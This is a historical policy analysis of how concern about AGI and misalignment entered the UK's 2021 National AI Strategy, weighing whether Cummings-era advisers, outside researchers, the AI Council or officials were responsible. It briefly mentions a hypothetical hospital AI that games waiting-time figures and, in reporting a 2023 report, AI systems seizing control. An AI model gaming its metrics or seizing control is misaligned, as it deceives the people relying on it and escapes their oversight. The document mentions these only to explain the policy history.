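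Two broader documents came out during those months, the Integrated Review of security and foreign policy in March and the Innovation Strategy in July. The AI strategy describes the Integrated Review as a search for "new paths for UK excellence in AI" that would bring prosperity and security, and mentions the review's plans for technical standards. According to the AI strategy, the Innovation Strategy placed AI among seven families of technology in which Britain had a competitive strength, and announced new visas for talented people. These references are about growth, security and recruitment, and are too brief to show whether either document discussed AGI.

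The four documents that deal at length with AI or research funding compare as follows. Johnson was Prime Minister throughout.

| Date | Document | Issuing body | Advisers in Number 10 | Wording on AGI, alignment or catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2020 | R&D Roadmap | BEIS | Cummings, Warner, Phillips, Mirza | None in the chapters on research, people and innovation |
| 6 January 2021 | AI Roadmap | AI Council | Warner, Phillips, Mirza | None |
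| 22 February 2021 | Reply to the Lords | DCMS and BEIS | Warner, Phillips, Mirza | None |
| 22 September 2021 | National AI Strategy | Office for AI, for DCMS and BEIS | Phillips, Mirza | "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence"; "extreme risks"; "catastrophic risks" |

### What the strategy contains on AGI

The National AI Strategy gives the government's view on AGI, but not in its opening pages. Kwasi Kwarteng and Nadine Dorries, who had replaced Oliver Dowden at DCMS a week earlier, signed a foreword about making Britain "a global AI superpower". The executive summary covers investment, spreading AI to every region and sector, and regulation that encourages innovation. The strategy's three formal goals are more AI discoveries in Britain, the greatest possible economic growth from AI, and the world's most trusted and pro-innovation system for governing it.

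AGI first appears on page 17, in a part of the introduction headed "The longer term". The UK Government began by noting that people had made promises about AI since the 1950s and that the results had always stayed "about 20 years away". It conceded that AGI might seem like science fiction, but wrote that concern about AI safety and systems out of line with human aims was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". Its first concern was the effect of existing systems, but it took "the firm stance" that the country had to watch how the technology developed, take the possibility of AGI seriously, and actively steer AI in a peaceful, "human-aligned direction".

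According to the passage, full AGI would transform almost every aspect of life, but AI could cause serious problems "long before any system 'wakes up.'" The phrase "wakes up" is unfortunate because it suggests that the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious. The alignment problem does not depend on consciousness. The hospital system that cuts its recorded waiting times by keeping patients off the list is misaligned whether or not it is conscious.

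The government chose its words carefully, writing of "extreme risks that could be made real with AGI" rather than existential risks. But the same passage links to a 2016 MIT Technology Review article by Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who say in its title that they are worried about the existential risk of AI. It also links to a page about AI from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Whoever drafted the passage knew the academic debate and wanted readers to see that serious people took part in it.

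The second passage is on page 60, under the heading "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", the last topic in the strategy's third part, on governing AI. It opens with the sentence about non-aligned AGI, then covers present dangers, including deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian states, and attacks on infrastructure. It says Britain needs protection from bad actors who use AI and also from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". This is the field's usual distinction between misuse, where a person does harm with an AI system, and loss of control, where the system causes harm that nobody wanted, both of which Cummings had discussed.

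Each passage is about 300 words long, and together they take up less than two pages of a document of more than 60, but the wording is unusually direct. The passages use the term AGI, whereas a department that only wanted to acknowledge the subject could have written a sentence about monitoring long-term developments.

### The commitments

The government attached five commitments to these passages, though it never listed all five in one place.

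| Commitment | Pages | Named owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate an assessment of long-term AI safety and risks across government, including a check of its technical expertise | 60–61 | Office for AI | None |
| Set up horizon scanning to make the government more aware of AI safety | 8–9 | None | Six months |
| Monitor progress in AI more precisely and promptly | 60 | None | None |
| Consider both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue | 60 | None beyond "central government" | None |
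| Work with national security bodies, defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risks | 8–9 and 60–61 | None | "12 months and beyond" |

The first commitment is the most concrete. The Office for AI was to coordinate the work of several departments and find out whether the government had people who understood the technology. It would also evaluate "research infrastructure", which probably meant checking whether officials or academics needed more computing power of their own to study advanced systems. Both would be useful, partly because a government without technical staff cannot judge a company's claim that its system is safe.

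The Office for AI was a natural choice because it was also responsible for delivering the whole strategy. As a joint unit of two economic departments, however, it could ask the Ministry of Defence or the intelligence agencies for their assessments but had no authority to demand them. The strategy gives no deadline for the office's own assessment and does not specify which minister or committee would receive it.

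Only the horizon scanning has a firm deadline. The government was supposed to set up "functions" for it by 22 March 2022, six months after the strategy was published, but the term could mean a team of twenty or one official with an added duty. This action appears in the summary at the front of the strategy, but the list of ten actions at the end of the governance section has the broader assessment instead. It is unclear whether these were two projects or one.

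The UK Government promised a "more precise and timely approach" to monitoring but did not choose anything to measure. It could, for example, have tracked the computing power used in the largest training runs, as Carey had done in the analysis Cummings used. The strategy does promise published indicators, but those were for judging the strategy's own progress and AI's effects on the economy and society. They would not necessarily show the government how close the leading laboratories were to AGI.

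The promise about national security could have mattered most, because security officials had budgets, access to secret information, the Prime Minister's attention and experience of planning for unlikely but very damaging events. But the government promised only to "consider" AI as a top-level security issue. That could have put AI on the agenda of the National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers that the Prime Minister chairs, or led to no more than a meeting.

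The fifth commitment has two versions. In the summary on pages 8–9, the aim is to learn what the public sector could do to "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". In the list at the end of the governance section, it is to learn how to "anticipate and prevent" those risks. Careless editing may explain this, but the two aims are different. Preventing a catastrophe might require slowing some research, and officials whose task was to advance AI would be reluctant to propose that.

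These items were a small part of the plan. Of the 39 actions in the summary, only the horizon scanning and the work on catastrophic risks deal with the long-term dangers of AI. The strategy gives no funding figures for the five commitments in either the passages or the lists of actions, though it mentions £46 million for research fellowships, £250 million for AI in the health service, and even £1 million for international research on data trusts, which are legal arrangements for looking after other people's data.

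The lack of money doesn't necessarily show a lack of interest. Those sums were mostly for programmes that had already begun, and the government did not put a figure on its new National AI Research and Innovation Programme either, although that was one of its main announcements. It said detailed plans for carrying out the strategy would follow later in the year. An assessment of risks also costs little compared with a research programme. But the work had no budget, and most of it had no named owner or deadline, so officials could easily let it slip when something more urgent came up.

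### Supporting measures

The same section lists several other measures that might reduce the risks, including the National Security and Investment Act. Parliament had passed the Act that spring, and it lets ministers block takeovers of sensitive companies. The UK Government planned to use it against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". Ministers could have used the Act to examine a sale like DeepMind's to Google, which Cummings had complained about. The strategy praises DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins and calls DeepMind "a UK-based AI company", but the passage does not mention that it belonged to Google.

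The government also planned to review its approach to emerging technologies in a National Resilience Strategy, and the Ministry of Defence would explain how it developed and used AI. The government expected the new research programme to help because its "emphasis on AI theory will support safety". This is the closest the section comes to a commitment to fund alignment research. The argument has some merit, because proving that a system will behave well requires a theory of how it works. But theory also helps people build more capable systems, and the programme's published aims include faster adoption of AI and stronger industry as well as trustworthy AI. A researcher who wanted money specifically for alignment would still have had to compete with other applicants.

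### How close it came to what Cummings had argued

On one important point, the government's position in the strategy was similar to Cummings's in his 2019 post. He had argued that experts were bad at predicting when a technology would arrive, so governments should work on the risks without waiting for them to agree. The government cited the history of failed promises as a reason for caution about dates, but said that the possibility of AGI deserved attention anyway.

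Cummings and the strategy differed most over the race to build advanced AI. Cummings thought competition between states and companies might push everyone to move too fast, although he also wanted Britain to matter in it. The strategy treats competition mainly as something to win. In it, the UK Government wrote that AI would shift the global balance of power and that people, data, computing power and finance all faced "huge global competition", and concluded that Britain needed more of each. The strategy's two passages on AGI do not discuss whether trying to remain an AI superpower could make a dangerous system more likely.

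A government could defend this by arguing that a country with no leading laboratories and few experts would have little influence over how others build AGI, so Britain might need to be good at AI to make it safer. The strategy comes close to this argument when it says that Britain should work with other countries on standards and rules, but its argument is about human rights, democratic values and trade. It does not propose the trusted global institution that Cummings thought necessary. The government planned to work through bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO, the kind of established organisation he had little faith in.

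The strategy also relies on monitoring to give enough warning. If problems appear first in weak systems, an official who follows progress closely can alert ministers in time to act. But Yudkowsky had argued, and Cummings had repeated, that people might get only one try with a system more capable than themselves. In that case, monitoring would be of limited use unless the government had already decided how to respond to a warning. The commitments include no such plan and are all about gathering information. Officials could have completed them all without any company changing what it built.

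This was perhaps reasonable for a first official statement on the subject. In 2021 there was no agreed test for dangerous capabilities, and rules written without one might have been useless. But the strategy did not provide more resources to reduce the risks, which had been Cummings's clearest request.

### Research money, government data and AGI

Official documents covered the advisers' three main technical interests very differently. Frontier research funding appeared in the Queen's Speech of October 2019, then in the manifesto, and had an £800 million budget by March 2020. The AI Council did not discuss AGI, but it noted that AI suited the "moonshot" programmes associated with ARPA and suggested a series of labs to build working prototypes. By September 2021 the government had already introduced a bill to create ARIA, so the AI strategy mentions the agency in only half a sentence.

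The strategy has other traces of the same outlook. The new research programme was to include ways of funding "high-risk ideas", and the UK Government observed that a small number of "luminary talents and their trainees" had produced a large share of recent breakthroughs in AI. This fits Phillips's motto, which put people before ideas and machines. The closing pages also give a role to a new Office for Science and Technology Strategy and a National Science and Technology Council, which were to drive science policy from the centre of government. Cummings and Vallance had asked for something very similar in their note to Johnson, and Vallance was still in government, so the idea did not depend on Cummings for support.

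Data science in government is the hardest of the three to connect with the advisers, because so many other people wanted it too. The National Data Strategy was published in September 2020, while Cummings and Warner were both in post, and one of its missions was to improve the government's use of data. In their February reply, ministers told the Lords that the government had named the leaders of a new Central Digital and Data Office in the Cabinet Office in January 2021. The AI strategy described an Integrated Data Programme at the Office for National Statistics, which would give officials "real-time evidence" for their decisions.

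Warner had wanted to link departments' records for much the same purpose. But the peers had asked for a chief data officer, and in March 2019, before Johnson took office, the statistics office already had a data science campus with training targets for government analysts. The most distinctive part of the advisers' programme was a unit in Number 10 that could check on departments, whereas the public work described in the strategy belongs to the Cabinet Office and the statisticians.

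Cummings had considered AGI potentially the most destructive of the dangers he wrote about, but the government took it up last. When AGI first appeared in a government AI policy document, the bill to create the agency he wanted was already before Parliament and the data unit had been running for about a year.

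## Who put AGI into the 2021 strategy?

No public source names the person who wrote the strategy's two passages on AGI. The Office for AI, BEIS and DCMS published the document jointly, and British governments don't usually credit the officials who draft their strategies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, mentions the section on catastrophic dangers in one sentence and doesn't say who wrote it.

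The advisers are obvious suspects. Cummings had written at length about machines with aims their makers never intended, and Phillips, who had worked with him, was still covering science and technology in the Policy Unit when the strategy came out. But the claim that their interest caused the passages holds only if four things are true:

1. At least one adviser was worried about AGI while officials were drafting the strategy.
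2. That adviser could see the draft and comment on it.
3. He asked for the passages, or for something like them.
4. The government would not have included them without him.

If only the first three are true, the adviser contributed to the text, but it might have said much the same without him.

### How strong is the case for the advisers?

Cummings was worried about AGI. In his March 2023 newsletter *Snippets 10*, he wrote that he had followed the debate about AI since 2000, and that he had arrived at Number 10 in July 2019 wearing a T-shirt from a visit to OpenAI, to make people think about technology and politics. He was still worried in June 2021, three months before the strategy, when someone asked him about AGI online. He replied that the first country to get it might be able to "subdue" all the others "and destroy us all", according to The Journal, an Irish news site.

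By then Cummings was out of government, so Phillips's views matter more. In *Mind games*, published in The Spectator, Phillips recalled conversations with AI researchers, but they are hard to date. Cummings wrote in his newsletter that 2022 was like the weeks before the first Covid lockdown, when anyone talking to the right people could see a tsunami coming while politicians carried on as normal. If that is right, Phillips's most frightening conversations may have come after the strategy was finished. He probably knew the basic argument by 2021, since he had worked for seven months with Cummings, who had blogged about it, but that does not show he wanted it in a government document. No statement by Mirza about AGI has come to light.

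The dates also rule out Cummings as a drafter. On 22 February 2021, three months after he left Number 10, ministers were still considering whether to have an AI strategy. Ben Warner stayed until 18 May, so he could have seen early work on it. He had also dealt with the Office for AI before he entered government.

Phillips was in the best position to influence the strategy. A minister who wants to publish a major strategy normally writes to colleagues on a Cabinet committee for their agreement. Number 10 sees the text, and the Policy Unit's adviser on the subject usually comments. Phillips also had a joint post with a Secretary of State, and if that was Kwarteng or Dowden, he might have seen drafts much earlier. His access is therefore likely, but this is an inference from how Whitehall usually works. No released document shows him reading or commenting on this strategy.

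No note, email or recollection on the public record shows an adviser asking for the passages about AGI. Cummings might have been expected to mention such a request in his newsletter, where he complained at length that the government had neglected AI. He took credit there for the data science team, which he said he had meant to help Number 10 deal with AI generally, and for an agreement to scrap the Ajax armoured vehicle, which he said others reversed after he left. He did not claim any part in the AI strategy. His silence supports what the dates already suggest about him, but it is little evidence about Phillips, who has not publicly claimed the passages either, as far as is known.

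The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the advisers were not the only people who knew about AGI. Ritchie and colleagues trace British concern about catastrophic risks from AI back to around 2012. In 2014 Stephen Hawking warned that full AI could end the human race, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI discussed machines that far surpass human abilities, and concluded that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". An official working on AI policy in 2021 would very likely have come across the subject.

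Foreign governments are a less likely source. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the European Commission's February 2020 white paper was about "excellence and trust", and an American commission on AI and national security warned in 2021 that the United States was unprepared to compete. Neither would have given British officials an obvious model for a passage on non-aligned AGI. The idea probably came from inside Britain, where many people besides the advisers could have suggested it.

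A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing evidence. Suppose it is 90% likely that Phillips was worried about AGI by the summer of 2021, 80% likely that he could then comment on the draft, and 40% likely that he would use that chance to ask for something on AGI. The probability that he contributed is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 29%. If there is also a 30% chance that the passages would not have appeared without his request, the probability that he caused them is about 9%. These numbers are guesses, and the 40% has especially little evidence behind it. Raising it to 80% would double the probability that he contributed, to 58%, but the probability that he caused the passages would still be only 17%.

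### Who else could have been responsible?

At least three other groups could have put AGI into the strategy: researchers outside government, the AI Council, and officials in the Office for AI. We would expect different evidence for each explanation, including the one about the advisers.

| Source of the passages | Expected timing | Expected wording | Expected testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers | While Cummings was in office, or later through Phillips | Close to Cummings's 2019 post | A claim by Cummings or Phillips |
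| Outside researchers | Soon after they published or briefed officials | Their own terms and proposals | A claim by them or their supporters |
| AI Council | From its January 2021 roadmap onwards | Close to the roadmap | Thanks from the government, or a member's account |
| Officials | Whenever they first drafted a full AI strategy | Cautious, with tasks for their own office | Silence |

The evidence that the advisers were responsible is fairly weak. No AI policy document mentioned AGI while Cummings was at Downing Street, so the explanation depends on Phillips. The strategy's wording only partly matches Cummings's 2019 post, because it leaves out the arms race. Cummings's answer in June 2021 was about a country getting AGI first and using it against others, whereas the strategy focused mainly on the risk of an unaligned machine. Neither Cummings nor Phillips has claimed credit for the passages.

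**Outside researchers.** The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof* in June 2021, four months after the reply to the Lords and three months before the strategy. Its writers included Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had advised the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science; Angus Mercer, who had worked in a Secretary of State's office; and Sophie Dannreuther, who had worked in the Cabinet Office. A commenter on an internet forum later credited the report with influencing policy at the highest levels, and gave the strategy's section on AGI as an example. The commenter was sympathetic to the report and assumed this connection rather than proving it.

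The wording offers some support, since "extreme risks", the government's phrase for what AGI might bring, was also Ord's usual term. His *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry of 2020–21, proposed an Extreme Risks Research Unit inside UKRI to commission work on AI and biological risks and on better forecasting. It also proposed an Extreme Risks Management Unit in the Cabinet Office or the Treasury, partly to give officials reasons to think about the long term when they spent money. The government created neither unit and gave the main assessment to the Office for AI instead. This is roughly what one would expect if officials had taken up Ord's concerns and fitted them to what their own office could do. But "extreme" is an ordinary word, and officials could easily have used the phrase without having read Ord.

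Other outsiders were making similar requests. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety*, a set of proposals for government, called on officials to work with AI safety researchers and advised academics to build or demonstrate agreement about the scale of the risk. The government later promised to work with leading researchers. Its remark that the concern was not confined to the fringes of the field would answer an official who doubted that such agreement existed. But the proposals mostly used the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that could rapidly and radically change human welfare or power, while the strategy's drafters preferred "AGI".

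The researchers were more careful than the forum commenter. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the head of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, issued a joint statement commending the government and asking it to fund its commitments in the coming Spending Review. They offered to support the work "however we can". The statement reads as if they were welcoming somebody else's document, although they might have written the same thing if they had quietly lobbied for the passages. They also counted AI safety research among the commitments, though the government had promised only that its emphasis on theory would support safety.

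The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* goes further, claiming that the centre's work has led governments worldwide to pay more attention to existential risk and introduce measures against it. British universities receive some of their public funding for showing that their research has such effects, so they have a reason to state the claim strongly. The claim is also general and does not show that the centre contributed to any particular sentence of the strategy.

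The **AI Council**'s access is better documented than anyone else's. The National AI Strategy says the Council "played a central role in gathering evidence". Its members met quarterly to advise the Office for AI. After publishing the roadmap, they consulted the wider AI community, partly through a survey with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

The roadmap left AGI out, which counts against the Council as the source. If the Council was the source, its members must have changed their minds between January and September 2021, or passed on concerns that they had not wanted to publish as their own. The concerns might have reached the government through Stuart Russell, since he contributed to the roadmap and the strategy links to his article on existential risk. But officials could have found the article, published in a magazine five years earlier,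 without his help.

The Council also included Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty, who had a connection to Number 10 through his brother, Ben Warner. The BBC's *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns* identified him as a member in June 2023. He told the BBC that existing kinds of rules could cover narrow AI, such as a program that looks for cancers in medical images, but that AGI would need different ones. He said nobody could give a good scientific reason why a machine as clever as people or cleverer should be safe. He wanted strong limits on the computing power that developers could use, and thought governments might eventually ban algorithms above a certain size. He had also signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

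Warner also advised ministers on data and AI through the Digital Economic Advisory Council, according to *Making sure Skynet behaves itself*, the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' notice for a talk he gave. But the BBC did not say when he had joined the AI Council, and what he told a reporter in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, is poor evidence of what he said in meetings two years earlier. The brothers worked in the same field and may have discussed AGI while Ben Warner was in Number 10, but nothing on the record connects such a conversation with the strategy.

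An official in the Office for AI, or in one of its two parent departments, almost certainly drafted the AGI wording, but it is unclear whether the idea was also theirs. The commitments seem to have been written by people who knew what their office could do without asking for money or new powers. Even Cummings, who seldom praised officials, wrote in 2023 that some people in government understood the stakes and that the few technical staff who cared had been given no reinforcements.

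This explanation is hard to test, because officials rarely discuss drafts in public and would be expected to stay silent whether they had the idea themselves or took it from Ord, Russell or Phillips. But it partly explains the timing, since the strategy gave these officials their first real chance to set out their own view of AI's long-term dangers. Perhaps nobody changed their mind between February and September, and *Future Proof* merely happened to come out in between.

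These explanations are compatible. The forum post *Opportunity to work in Downing Street and influence UK* shows that some outsiders had seen the advisers as a way into government since the job advertisement of January 2020. A researcher might have briefed an official, who wrote a paragraph that Phillips then supported when it reached Number 10. Phillips might also have helped by leaving the paragraph in when another adviser could have cut it for fear of headlines about killer robots. A decision not to cut it would leave almost no trace in the files.

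### Does Phillips's complaint count against him?

In 2023 Phillips complained that nothing had been done for three or four years, a period that includes the strategy. His complaint leaves it unclear whether he had fought for the passages. If he had, he might have mentioned them as an exception, but he could also have said that nothing had been done because little had come of the two pages he won.

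The complaint is therefore only weak evidence against his involvement. For example, if there was a 60% chance that he would have complained like this after helping to get the passages in, and an 80% chance if he had not helped, an initial estimate of 50% that he was involved would fall to 43%. The complaint is much better evidence about what followed the strategy, because promises that had led to action would have been hard for him to ignore.

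His proposals from the same year also suggest that he was unhappy with delivery. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), a report for Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague, proposed sharpening the Office for AI to improve its foresight. The government had promised horizon scanning on AI safety by March 2022, so Phillips evidently did not think it was doing that job well enough by June 2023. The report also proposed dissolving the AI Council. That would be surprising if Phillips remembered the Council as the body that had got AGI into government policy, although he could have had other reasons for wanting to close it.

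### Which records would settle it?

The most useful record would be the dated drafts with tracked changes. If the passages were already in the Office for AI's first full draft, an official probably wrote them, perhaps after talking to outsiders. If they first appeared in a version that came back from Number 10, the case for Phillips would be strong. The "Version 1.2" label on the public PDF refers to the published edition, so it doesn't help trace the earlier drafts.

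The clearance letters between departments would show who asked for late changes and which ministers objected. Dorries took over DCMS only a week before publication, so the relevant letters probably date from Dowden's time. Minutes of the AI Council's 2021 meetings would show whether members discussed AGI after the roadmap, and that year's membership list would show whether Marc Warner was a member. Emails and meeting logs could show whether Ord or his colleagues had briefed the drafters, and whether Phillips had put them in touch.

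None of these papers is known to have been released. A freedom of information request for them would now have to go to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has absorbed the Office for AI. The department could cite the exemption for the formulation of government policy, but it would have to weigh that against the public interest in disclosure, and its case for secrecy is weaker now that the policy is five years old. If the papers aren't released on request, departments normally transfer the records they keep to the National Archives after 20 years, which in this case means about 2041.

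Interviews would be quicker. Nobody appears to have published one with the officials who drafted the strategy, and an interviewer could also ask Phillips whether he commented on it. Their answers would need checking against the drafts, because AGI has become much more prominent since 2021 and several people might now wrongly remember adding it.

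## Did the interest fade after Cummings left?

Cummings left Downing Street on Friday 13 November 2020, according to DW's *Early exit for UK PM's top adviser Dominic Cummings?* (2020). Lee Cain, Johnson's director of communications, left the same week, after what RNZ's *Boris Johnson's top adviser Dominic Cummings leaves No 10* called a power struggle. Cain had worked with Cummings on the Leave campaign, but his job was dealing with the press. Warner, Phillips, Mirza and Vallance all stayed. The government had lost only one of the people who worked on science and data, though he was the one best able to get Johnson's attention.

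### The advisers who stayed

Ten days after Cummings left, Lambert (2020) wrote in *What Dominic Cummings' departure has meant for Boris Johnson* that some Number 10 insiders had found him more of a bottleneck than a lynchpin. They may have been right about the government as a whole, but Phillips had made headway on Covid testing only once Cummings called a meeting. After November, Phillips had to persuade Mirza or work through Vallance to get a meeting like that.

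The team had lost some of its freedom before Cummings left. In Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, Warner recalled that during the first lockdown he could buy survey data on public behaviour under emergency purchasing rules. By the second lockdown, he said, officials had blocked that route. The second lockdown began in England on 5 November 2020, eight days before Cummings left Downing Street.

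Warner says he left on 18 May 2021. Ten days later, Sputnik International's *'Clearout of Anyone Linked With Dom'* (2021) reported that he was leaving, under a headline that presented his departure as part of a purge. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its story came out two days after Cummings told MPs that Johnson had mishandled the pandemic. If Warner's date is right, he left before that hearing, so his departure can't have been a punishment for it. Johnson's staff may still have wanted Cummings's friends out.

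The data work continued without either of them. Warner said that the Number 10 Innovation Fellowship, which brings in talented officials to work on hard problems, had been a pilot with around eight people in his time and had since become "a really powerful organisation". He also said that governments had not built "sufficiently" on 10DS, the data science unit. He founded the unit and now runs a company that wants to sell software for predicting public opinion to the government, so he is not a neutral judge of either.

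Phillips stayed until September 2022, about 22 months longer than Cummings, but he could rarely start a new policy. Warner, recalling his work on Johnson's green industry plan, said that once a policy reached Number 10 there was only "a limited window to reflect and give feedback". An adviser who first saw the National AI Strategy at that stage might have got a paragraph changed but would have struggled to add a new programme with a budget.

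Phillips had another opportunity after the strategy came out. The government had promised to set up horizon scanning on AI safety by 22 March 2022, and as an adviser in the Policy Unit he could have asked the Office for AI for monthly updates. The public record does not show whether he did. His position also weakened as Mirza resigned in February 2022 and Johnson announced in July that he would step down. By convention, an outgoing Prime Minister leaves large new decisions to the next one.

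### The science bodies of June 2021

The biggest change to how the centre of government handled science came seven months after Cummings left. On 21 June 2021 Johnson announced a National Science and Technology Council, a committee of Cabinet ministers that he would chair. A new Office for Science and Technology Strategy in the Cabinet Office would support it, according to The Engineer's *PM to establish new National Science and Technology Council*. Vallance would run the office as National Technology Adviser while staying on as Chief Scientific Adviser.

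Cummings and Vallance had asked for something very like this office in their November 2020 note to Johnson. But Louise Dunsby, a deputy director of the office, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Delivering a UK science and technology strategy*, 2022) that it came from the Integrated Review of security and foreign policy. The government had promised in that review to set up new structures at the centre of government, and Andrew McCosh, who became the office's director-general, then worked out what they should be.

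Both accounts could be true, since the note came four months before the review. No published paper connects the note to the review, but Vallance co-wrote the note and then got the job of running the office, so he could have carried the idea forward himself. This part of the programme did better after Cummings left, and a Cabinet committee could commit departments to a decision, which no adviser can do.

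AI was not among the stated priorities. The government said that one of the office's first tasks would be to review which "technology bets" Britain should make, and the examples in The Engineer were net zero, cancer research and keeping people safe at home and abroad. By February 2022 the council had four areas of focus, which Vallance (2022), in *UK's quest to be a global science superpower*, listed:

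- a sustainable and resilient environment
- health and life sciences
- security and defence
- a digital and data-driven economy

AI would fit under the last of these, and arguably under all four. But they are aims rather than technologies, and McCosh told the peers a month later that he was deliberately not listing technologies yet. His staff were still working out how to choose them, and would consider what the country wanted to achieve, how strong Britain was in each field, and the technology's potential or risk. The office then had about 20 people and hoped to reach 45 by the end of the following year, with around a third on loan from outside government.

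One exchange at that hearing shows how officials were thinking about AI. Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had recently sat on a Lords inquiry into extreme risks. He asked how the new bodies would help departments plan for such risks together. McCosh gave the National AI Strategy as his example of departments working together, describing it as a plan for harnessing AI to "our national prosperity and well-being". His office would help turn it into a delivery plan, with a clear job for each department. Stuart Wainwright, who ran the Government Office for Science, did address major crises, using biosecurity as his example.

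The hearing took place on 15 March 2022, a week before the deadline for the horizon scanning on AI safety. McCosh, who was also a deputy national security adviser, was well placed to know about that work. A question about extreme risks gave him an obvious opening to mention it, but he didn't. He was speaking off the cuff, so this doesn't prove that nobody was doing the work, but it does suggest that the people at the centre thought of the strategy as an economic plan.

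The peers were not convinced that the new structure would deliver much. UK Parliament's *Unfocused science and technology strategy risks science superpower becoming an empty slogan* records that their report that August welcomed the council but told the government to concentrate on carrying out its plans. AI became a named priority the following spring, when the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) put it among the five technologies most critical to Britain, along with quantum technology, engineering biology, semiconductors and future telecoms, according to the Henry Royce Institute. Times Higher Education's *Rishi Sunak unveils £370 million science superpower blueprint* (2023) dates the announcement to 6 March 2023, more than 20 months after Johnson launched the council and three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

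### Extinction without AI

On 22 September 2021, the day the government published the National AI Strategy, Johnson gave a speech about human extinction (*PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, Johnson, 2021). He told world leaders that an average mammal species lasts about a million years and that humans had used up about 200,000 of theirs. He said that if a species' lifetime were an 80-year human life, humanity would be 16, old enough to do itself fatal harm. He took part of this from Toby Ord, whom he quoted by name.

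The speech was about climate change. Johnson wanted other countries to make commitments before the COP26 summit in Glasgow, which was 40 days away. In its press release that morning, the UK government also presented the extinction passage as being about climate change. Johnson mentioned AI once, when he praised start-ups that used AI and robots to produce more food. Two years earlier, he had spoken in the same hall mainly about "the looming threat of artificial intelligence run amok", in the words of UN News' *UK's Johnson warns of dystopian digital future* (2019).

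Ord ranked the dangers very differently. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten from unaligned AI and one in a thousand from climate change. Johnson had borrowed the image and applied it to a danger that Ord considered a hundred times less likely to cause such a catastrophe. So ten months after Cummings left, somebody in Number 10 was reading people who worried about existential risk, or at least talking to them, but their main worry, unaligned AI, did not get into the speech.

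The Prime Minister was about to host COP26, which is enough to explain why he didn't spend time on AGI at the UN, whatever he thought of it. Nor can one speech establish that he never raised the subject between November 2020 and the end of 2021. That would take a search of everything Number 10 published in those fourteen months. Still, it is hard to think of a better occasion to mention AGI than a speech on extinction that quoted Ord, given on the day his government published its first words on the subject. Chris Philp, a DCMS minister who had taken over the technology brief the week before, launched the strategy at a much smaller event, an industry conference in London (*Minister Chris Philp's speech at the AI Summit*).

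### Who came back in 2023

Two Prime Ministers later, several people with links to Cummings were working on AI policy.

Phillips was one of four authors of the report on AI that the Tony Blair Institute published for Blair and Hague on 13 June 2023. It included existential risk among the dangers of AI, warning that systems smarter than people might seize control in pursuit of their objectives. Its main proposals for Number 10 were these:

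1. Number 10 and DSIT should set up a joint science and technology team, whose first members would work mainly on AI. Specialist advisers should regularly be "in the room" with the Prime Minister.
2. The head of the government's new Foundation Model Taskforce, which was to work on the most capable AI systems, should report directly to the Prime Minister. The taskforce should hire its own people and have protection from the Treasury's normal processes.
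3. The Prime Minister should push departments to decide faster and to avoid long commitments that AI might make obsolete.
4. Number 10 should study how to assess the effects of AI before making policy, and try this first on a few very expensive or irreversible decisions.

The paper also proposed a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, to test the most capable models and look for ways to control them. It might judge whether superintelligence was likely within two years and help coordinate a slowdown. The laboratory would have legal freedoms modelled on ARIA's legislation. The paper recommended giving ARIA at least £2 billion a year, none of it reserved for AI.

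Much of this is the advisers' old programme applied to a new subject. The authors objected to Treasury business cases, as the advisers had when they designed ARIA, and wanted part of the taskforce to resemble an office of ARPA. Cummings had never published a plan for reducing the risks of AGI, but by 2023 Phillips and his co-authors had one that included an institution, a budget and a reporting line.

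The Tony Blair Institute report is weak evidence that the interest continued inside government, though. It criticises the most recent British government strategy on AI for making "little to no mention of AGI". If this means the 2021 strategy, "little" is fair, but the criticism is odd if Phillips had fought for that strategy's passages on AGI. One of Phillips's three co-authors may have written the sentence, or it may refer to a later paper.

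Ian Hogarth, the investor whose essay "AI nationalism" Cummings had recommended in 2019, took over the taskforce that same month. He reported to the Prime Minister, as proposed in the Blair-Hague report. But the government announced his appointment only five days after the report was published, so it had almost certainly settled the terms already. It had launched the taskforce in April.

Henry de Zoete had known Cummings longer. He was a special adviser in the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013, while Cummings also worked there, and later worked on Vote Leave's digital campaign. He joined the board of the Cabinet Office in 2020 and became Rishi Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Henry de Zoete*, he led the government's work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the AI Safety Institute. By the time Sunak appointed him, he had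 also founded and sold a technology company, so Sunak had reasons to choose him that were unrelated to Cummings.

Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, was one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. He got the ARIA job more than a year and a half after Cummings left. Clifford had spent 12 years investing in new technology companies, the sort of background any government would look for in both roles.

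### A network or a cause?

Few people in British politics took AGI seriously before 2022, and many of those who did knew one another or had read the same things. When Sunak suddenly needed people who understood the subject, he was likely to end up with some of them whether or not Cummings had ever worked in Number 10. We would expect them to reappear whether the interest had survived in government since 2020 or had died out there and restarted from scratch, so timing is a better test of which happened.

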